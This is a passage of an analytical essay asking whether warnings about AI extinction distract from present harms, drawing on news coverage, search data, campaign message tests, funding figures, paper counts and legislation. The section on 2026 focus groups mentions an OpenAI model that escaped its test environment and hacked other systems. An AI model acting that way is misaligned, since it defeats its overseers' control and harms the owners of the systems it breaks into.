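Some outlets can also differ greatly from the average. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites the independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented journalism that emphasizes claims about extinction. Existential risk was still a minor subject for both right-leaning and left-leaning outlets. Allaham and colleagues found it in 9.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% of those from left-leaning ones, compared with 0.7% and 2.4%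 for environmental risks. In the United States, according to *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), right-leaning outlets gave misinformation almost as much space as left-leaning ones did, but their coverage of AI's dangerous capabilities concentrated on mass harm, extinction and loss of control.

Google searches are another sign of what interests people. In data from 2022 and 2023, after adjusting for general interest in AI, a rise of one standard deviation (a measure of how much something usually varies) in searches about existential risk was associated with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches about AI and copyright. It was also associated with rises of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and 0.4 in searches for Emily Bender. There was no clear link for most other present harms and their critics.

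The copyright figure fits the distraction claim, but it is weak evidence because lawsuits and new products also affected what people searched for. The figure for Bender suggests that extinction warnings may have brought some critics a larger audience. Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan all gained Twitter followers unusually quickly around the time of the 2023 warnings, perhaps because reporters wanted someone who disagreed with the warnings.

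### Which warnings persuade people

Some campaigners who fear extinction have concluded that it is a poor subject for a campaign. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which warnings about AI would make them most likely to sign a petition or contact a politician. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. This method forces people to choose between messages, unlike the ratings in the headline experiments.

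Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Existential risk came last overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. A possible counterexample is *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that affected American opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that the danger didn't seem abstract to viewers, because they had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War.

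The test shows only that people usually preferred the other messages to extinction warnings, which could still persuade some people. Each theme had just three messages, so a single bad one could lower the average considerably. Without one low-scoring message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, the mental health theme would have scored about zero, the middle of the scale. And people who say a message would make them write to a politician often don't write.

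The researchers also have a stake in the answer. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and take part in public campaigns about AI. They want voters to demand rules that would reduce the risk of extinction, among other dangers, and they were already arguing for a campaign based on everyday harms. But they had no obvious reason to make talk of extinction look unpopular for its own sake, since they say early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act.

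Their result is only indirect evidence about the distraction claim. If people find extinction less compelling than jobs and children, hearing about it probably won't stop them from thinking about those subjects. But a campaigner who has two minutes on television and spends them on extinction can't use them to talk about jobs. If the goal is to get the public to act, that may waste the time even if nobody is distracted.

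The survey also took place before the events of 2026 gave people a more concrete picture of losing control of AI. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held focus groups in which conservatives and liberals gave moment-by-moment reactions to messages about AI. According to *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), one line of argument worked with men and women in both political groups. It began with jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children, moved on to the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, and then turned to a future catastrophe. Focus groups are too small to show how the whole country would react. But if this order works, present harms help people to take extinction seriously, and a campaign can address both.

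Politicians may respond differently from the public. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, written by a campaigner, argues that extinction is the wrong way to build mass support, but reports that a team of three at the campaign group ControlAI used it to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to publicly back AI safety measures. We therefore can't use a survey of voters to determine whether extinction is crowding other subjects out of parliament.

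### Money

The critics' most striking figures are about funding. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. The main funders listed in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gave a total of about $550 million in 2025 and expect to give roughly $1.8 billion in 2026, though many of the bulletin's figures are estimates and it counts some grants twice.

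The largest comparable effort on AI's effects on society is much smaller. In 2025, ten foundations promised $500 million over five years for work on democracy, education, culture, jobs and security, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. That is $100 million a year, about an eighteenth of what the safety funders expect to give in 2026. The foundations' shared fund gave $8 million in its first grants and set aside another $10 million for an open call, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026).

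This is an imperfect comparison between extinction and present harms. The ten foundations also make other grants, and governments and universities pay for a lot of research on discrimination and privacy. Some safety money also goes to existing problems. For example, the OpenAI Foundation, which is expected to give $250 million in 2026 according to the bulletin, includes AI's effects on young people in the same programme as the safety of AI models.

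Even if the gap is as large as it looks, it doesn't show that one cause took money from the other. Funding for work on present harms also grew after the extinction warnings. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years ($114,000 a year), and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years (about $443,000 a year). That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms. Some of these grants may have been in preparation before the warnings, but critics who expected donors to lose interest in present harms can't cite 2023 as an example.

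Coefficient Giving's money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who also support about a dozen other causes. If they had never heard of extinction by AI, they might have spent more on global health than on algorithmic bias. Their concern about AI also did not stop them from giving more to prevent pandemics, and their biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in 2026.

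### Researchers

A young computer scientist who sees so much more money for safety may well choose it over ethics. The best data on this come from *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), which uses language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by subject. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of all papers. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213. In 2025 safety papers outnumbered ethics papers for the first time, and at the mainstream technical conferences they made up 6.4% of papers, against 4.2% for ethics.

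Ethics' share of all papers rose from 4.6% to 6.0%. It should have fallen if safety had been drawing researchers away from ethics in large numbers. The count can't rule out that ethics would have grown faster without the competition.

Most of the safety papers weren't about extinction either. Nearly three quarters dealt with how models work internally, how to attack them to find their weaknesses, or how to train them to behave. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. Some researchers publish such work outside the main conferences, so the full total is higher. But it would be a mistake to count every safety paper as work drawn away from present harms by fear of extinction.

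Silva has a stronger case about what safety researchers leave out. Only 11.3% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups in their summaries, compared with 77.8% of ethics papers. Eight safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. Part of this gap comes from Silva's definitions, which count most work on social bias in language models as ethics, as Silva acknowledges. But Silva also describes research showing that filters for toxic language, and training meant to make models behave well, can harm speakers of African American English. The researchers who documented these harms presented their work as ethics, even though the harms came from tools meant to make AI safer.

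In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg (2025) studied 6,442 papers and found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. This suggests a different problem from the one critics usually describe. People can suffer because the two fields rarely work together, even if neither takes researchers from the other.

### Law

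Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making, makes one of the most detailed cases that extinction talk has distracted lawmakers. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) writes that when officials in Washington and Brussels described the risks of AI in 2016 and 2021, they meant proven dangers and never mentioned the collapse of society. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning that AI could cause extinction and, within seconds, praised voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up. She later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. Tobacco companies had fought regulation by casting doubt on the harm their products did, and Kayser-Bril thinks AI companies found that exaggerating a future danger worked better.

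The order of these events is suggestive, but it doesn't show that one caused the other. The AI Act still had its rules on uses such as hiring and credit when the EU adopted it in 2024, after the speech. The Commission formally proposed to delay and loosen parts of the Act in November 2025, more than two years after the speech, when companies and several governments were complaining that the rules made Europe less competitive. That complaint would have been about as persuasive if nobody had mentioned extinction.

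The extinction warnings of 2023 didn't stop US lawmakers from working on present harms. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) report in *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* that members of Congress proposed 181 bills related to AI that year, up from 88 the year before. State legislators introduced 191 and passed 14, including limits on the use of AI to profile people and rules on deepfakes in political advertising. ChatGPT probably did more than the warnings to prompt this work, since it made lawmakers notice AI in general.

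Hatz and colleagues also surveyed 1,028 elected officials from American counties, towns and cities, about half of them in spring 2022 and the rest in May and June 2023. Leading scientists and executives published their statement on extinction while the second survey was under way. Between the two surveys, officials' expectations of harms such as surveillance, misinformation and lost jobs did not change significantly, and neither did their support for checking hiring software for bias. Their general support for regulating AI rose, especially among Republicans, most of whom favoured it by the second survey.

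If the warnings had made officials forget about present harms, the survey should have shown some sign of it. But it didn't ask about extinction, so nobody knows how many of the officials had absorbed the warnings. Most also thought their local government was unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years. Distraction is a greater risk for people with a crowded agenda and real power over AI. At the Bletchley Park summit, three of the four discussions about risks concerned extreme dangers, and the fourth concerned harms to society, such as threats to democracy and equality. The organisers said in advance that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. Critics can test that defence by checking whether those bodies and governments gave present harms the time that the summit did not.
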